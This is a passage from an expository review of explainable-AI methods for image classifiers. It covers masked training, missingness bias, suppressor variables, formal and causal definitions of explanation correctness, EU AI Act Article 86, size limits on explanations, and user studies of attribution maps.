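Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta avoided fills by training a network to cope with missing information in Connect Four. In this game, two players drop coloured pieces into a 6 × 7 grid, and the first to line up four wins. During training, they hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces but still showed which squares were occupied, so the network always knew the legal moves. In a photograph, by contrast, a network can often infer a hidden pixel from its neighbours.

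One network trained with up to half of the colours hidden. When shown all the colours, it won 66% of its games against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, while a network always trained with full information won 94%. The first network still played well enough that none of the researchers could beat it.

The rules of the game also make it possible to check explanations, because when a move completes a line of four, the other three pieces in the line are the reason it wins. The team collected 500 positions in which the network was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They estimated Shapley values by sampling, using only positions with at least half of the colours visible. In at least 75% of cases, two or more of the three highest-scoring pieces belonged to the winning line.

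Including positions with fewer visible colours made the results worse, even with a second network that had trained with anything from none to all of the colours hidden. When more than half were hidden, its moves were essentially random in many positions, probably because its training did not define a sensible move for an almost unknown board. Wäldchen and colleagues suggested adding an "I don't know" answer, which Arthur can give in the later Merlin-Arthur classifier.

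In a tournament with 1,000 games per pairing, each attribution method chose which half of the colours to show the network. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and an optimiser did best, and SmoothGrad did worst. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and the plain gradient also found the winning pieces more often than sampled Shapley values did, so the sound theory behind Shapley values did not produce the best explanations by this measure. But the network may have used different pieces from the ones that make a move good under the rules. The optimiser sometimes chose other pieces that led the network to the same move.

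### Masked training and dropped tokens

The same idea works to some extent for photographs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random. Removing patches then changed its predictions much less, and its LIME maps now beat the random ones. As with ROAR, however, the maps then explain the retrained network instead of the original.

Vision transformers can leave out hidden patches instead of filling them in. They turn each 16 × 16 patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and their attention layers accept any number of tokens. When the tokens for large parts of the image were left out, an ordinary transformer kept most of its predictions, and retraining it on incomplete images made little difference. Its LIME maps also outperformed those from other networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*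 (2025) shows further images that transformers classify correctly with tokens missing but ResNet-50 misclassifies with the same regions masked.

Dropping tokens also avoids the inpainter's error, since nothing paints the water back in. The invented cat is still possible, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and so reveal the outline of the gap. The method can only remove whole patches. The LIME maps no longer depend on a fill colour because there isn't one, so their consistency is not evidence that they are right.

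Using a vision transformer does not solve the problem by itself either. The network that missed the tumour was one, but Sridhar and colleagues had blacked out the patches instead of dropping them. Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. It fits W and b so that predictions on masked images match the original predictions as closely as possible. This is a convex problem, so ordinary training can find the best solution. With the correction, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on brain scans preserved more of the network's original confidence when kept alone.

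MCal needs only the logits, which makes it practical for a customer without the weights. But it trains towards the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, and in that case a good classifier should change its answer. The usual measure of missingness bias has a gap as well. It compares how often the network predicts each class before and after masking:

bias = Σ q(c) log₂ [q(c) / p(c)],

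where p(c) is the share of complete images that the network assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of masked ones. If masking changes an even split between "tumor" and "healthy" to 10% and 90%, the bias is 0.53 bits. If masking instead reverses every prediction, the split stays even and the measured bias is 0.

### Checking a fill before relying on it

Whether a fill is good enough depends on the question being asked. For a claim about realistic images, an auditor can train a detector to tell filled images from real ones. If the detector is right 80% of the time on equal numbers of each, the average of t over the images is at least 0.6, and the fill is poor. Accuracy no better than chance is weaker evidence that the fill is good, because a stronger detector might still tell the images apart.

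The auditor can check whether the mask's outline is causing the "cat" output by applying the same mask and fill to unrelated pictures. If the classifier still outputs "cat", the outline is the cause. To check whether a fill hides reliance on water, the auditor can train a classifier that must use the water, similar to Zhou and colleagues' approach with altered photographs, and measure the precision of the ship's pixels under that fill. If their precision is high, the fill cannot reveal this kind of shortcut.

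An auditor can also report the precision under several fills. For three fills, 958 queries each are enough to keep all three estimates within 0.05 of the true values with 95% confidence. In the ship example, the precision would be about 0.99 with inpainting and 0.10 with backgrounds from other photographs, a gap large enough to give an engineer good reason to test the water's effect directly.

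## Whether the guaranteed quantity is what users need

Suppose an auditor has chosen a suitable fill-in distribution and shown that a marked region of a brain scan has a precision of at least 0.9 for the predicted class, "tumor". A doctor then knows that the classifier would usually still predict "tumor" if the rest of the scan were replaced with tissue drawn from that distribution, but not whether the region contains a tumor or whether the prediction would change without that region.

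### Three targets

Someone who asks which pixels matter may want any of three things:

- the pixels the model relies on
- the pixels that are informative about the true class
- the pixels, or the things they show, that cause the class in the world

The Fisher vector classifier relied on the source tag, and the tag was informative about the class in that dataset, but adding the tag to a picture of a car doesn't make it a picture of a horse. A dog's tail may be informative about the class even if a network ignores it. In most photographs the pixels don't cause the class. The dog causes the pixels that show its muzzle, and repainting those pixels wouldn't change the animal.

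Causes matter when someone wants to act on an explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour might change a model's output without affecting the condition.

Abductive explanations and sampling bounds are about the classifier's output, and therefore about what the model relies on, whereas true-class precision and mutual information are about what is informative. None of these guarantees covers causes in the world.

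### Suppressor variables

A classifier can need a pixel that, on its own, carries no information about the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two features. Let y be the true class, 1 or −1, and let d be a disturbance independent of y, such as the lighting. A pixel on the object records x₁ = y + d, and a pixel on the background records x₂ = d. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ is always right because subtracting x₂ removes the disturbance and leaves y.

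Suppose d is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The background pixel alone carries 0 bits about the class. The object pixel alone carries half a bit, because its values 2 and −2 reveal the class but 0, which occurs half the time, does not. Together the two pixels carry the full bit. A feature like x₂, which is uninformative on its own but helps remove noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

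The table compares two images of class 1. For the sufficient subsets, x₁ may vary from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1.

| | Bright light, image (2, 1) | Dim light, image (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) and interventional Shapley values | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Minimal sufficient subset | object pixel | both pixels |
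| Information in the background pixel alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information in both pixels | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In dim light, Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to the background pixel, x₂. This attribution is faithful to the model, since changing x₂ alone changes f, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the background indicates the class. The sufficient subset also includes x₂ in dim light, because the prediction depends entirely on x₂ once x₁ is fixed at 0.

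A mutual-information bound excludes x₂ alone but allows the pair, because it applies to the selected pixels as a set. Even a strong bound from a Merlin-Arthur classifier therefore doesn't show that each selected pixel is informative.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a version with Gaussian noise. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor some importance, and the suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because setting x₂ to 0 leaves f = x₁, which doesn't determine the class in half of the images, so a map scores better for marking x₂.

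*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes but whose marker has a different normal level in each. An accurate model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly take it for a risk factor.

Maps may not separate these cases in photographs either. *Feature salience* tested classifiers trained on pictures of cats and dogs with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether training had linked the watermark to the class explained at most 3%. This weakens the horse classifier's map as evidence that LRP detects shortcuts, but it does not undermine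 the experiments that added and removed the tag.

### The case for a formal definition of correctness

Haufe and colleagues blame these misreadings on researchers inventing explanation algorithms first and then looking for uses, so that nobody has defined what a correct result would be. They want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and then design a method. Proofs and synthetic data with known answers would show whether the method solves the problem.

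They propose that many uses require the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the true class. The Pattern method meets this condition in the example above. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives (1, 0).

The association property is too strict as a general definition. Suppose two pixels are independently black or white with equal probability, and an image belongs to the class "object" when exactly one of them is white. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it. Under the association property, neither could receive credit. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that scoring features one at a time is not enough, because some features may be informative only in combination.

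Engineers also have good reason to want the suppressor marked. If a new lamp brightens only the background by 3, then x₂ = d + 3 and f = y − 3, which is negative for both classes. A map that gave x₂ zero importance would hide this weakness. Chen and colleagues think it is best for most explanations to be true to the model, though they note that observational values can help reveal when a model depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features.

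Other researchers disagree about which version of Shapley values should be the default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. Aas and colleagues object that interventional values can assign implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

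Haufe and colleagues' argument is strongest for audits. A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another feature. A regulator needs to know which, but cannot tell from the weights or an attribution map without information about the data.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reply that faithfulness is a meaningful requirement but an incomplete one. A test must also specify which changes to the input to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse a ranking. For example, let the score be 0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃, with all three pixels equal to 1:

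| Explanation | Score with only this pixel | Score without this pixel |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.6 | 1 |
| Third pixel | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first pixel is the better explanation if the goal is to preserve the score, and the third is better for finding a pixel whose removal lowers it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the choice. This is compatible with Haufe and colleagues' demand for formal definitions, but it means there will be several definitions.

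### Causes in the world

Identifying causes requires knowledge that the classifier and its training data usually can't supply. Martin and Haufe consider a glucose test taken by a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where "diabetes" is 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But for a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 99.7% if the carbohydrate intake was 40 and 2.3% if it was 100, because a large breakfast explains the high reading.

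Conditional Shapley values therefore treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This inference is sound for diagnosis but is not a basis for dietary advice. Martin and Haufe's alternative calculates what would happen if someone intervened to set the other features. Setting the glucose reading this way breaks its link with diabetes, so breakfast receives no importance. The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and few image datasets include one.

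### What the law asks for

In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the rules and their purpose require these reasons to reflect what the model actually based its decision on. They examined a bank's proposed procedure, which ranks notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley-based contribution of their listed reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

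Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, but excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different annex, so a patient usually couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a scan classifier's role in a decision. The article doesn't require explanations to meet a precision bound or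 any other measure of accuracy or faithfulness, though a court might decide that a false explanation isn't "meaningful".

### Why a bound needs a limit on size

An explanation that consists of the whole image has a precision of 1 for the predicted class and contains all the available information about the true class. A program could therefore satisfy a bound on precision or information by returning every image unchanged, without examining the classifier.

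Merlin-Arthur classifiers prevent this by limiting the number of pixels Merlin may select. Kelly and Chockler instead require explanations to be minimal, as do the researchers who verify networks, but a minimal explanation can still be large. For example, if a classifier reports the majority colour of 101 black-or-white pixels, every minimal sufficient subset for an all-white image contains 51 pixels.

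If exceptions are allowed and the hidden pixels are black or white at random, keeping 13 white pixels gives a precision of about 0.92 for the predicted class. With a limit of five pixels, the best precision possible with any explanation method is about 0.70, because the classifier's decision depends evenly on the whole image.

Stricter requirements can also make explanations much larger. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin example, a very small region of the photograph was enough for the classifier to assign the same class, but an explanation that also had to match the classifier's original confidence took up 82% of the image.

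A size limit doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the class in its choice of pixels. Choosing one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of two classes takes only one bit, so Merlin-Arthur training also needs Morgana. A small number of pixels also doesn't ensure that a person can understand them. Turan and colleagues replaced pixels with concepts partly because pixel masks are hard to interpret.

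### Whether maps help people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heat maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 lay users an image, a 34-layer network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. One type of heat map came from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier. Each user answered 30 scored questions about either ImageNet photographs or dog breeds, including images altered to fool the network.

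| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, users who saw the learned mask did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. In a separate test, eleven AI experts found similar images more useful than Grad-CAM.

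The results for unaltered ImageNet photographs were more favourable. Accuracy was 80.8% for an automatic rule that accepted confident labels, 84.8% for people who saw the confidence, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heat map, after weighting to match the full dataset. But people who saw the conspicuous-object map also beat the automatic rule by at least about six points, so a map can help by drawing attention to the object even if it contains no information about the classifier.

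In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues measured understanding more directly. Their 1,150 participants studied images together with a network's predictions, and most groups also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers on new images without maps. Each condition had 30 participants after the team removed uncooperative ones. A control group saw maps that didn't depend on the network. The table averages accuracy over three sessions:

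| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Once a map highlights the snow, a person can easily guess the rule. On ImageNet, where participants had to work out why the network failed, none of the six attribution methods tested helped them meaningfully. The difficulty of telling what feature a highlighted region contained was a better predictor of the methods' failures than faithfulness scores were.

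Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim studied the harder task of detecting a network's reliance on an artefact without knowing what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on planted artefacts and found that the explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing this, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

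In the 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve how well people and AI perform together. They also warn that people may accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct. A certificate could make this worse if users mistake a guarantee about the explanation for a guarantee about the diagnosis.

No published study appears to have tested certified explanations on users. Colin and colleagues' design would suit such a test. One group could study regions with certified precision while another studies uncertified regions of the same size. Both groups would then predict the network's answers on new images.
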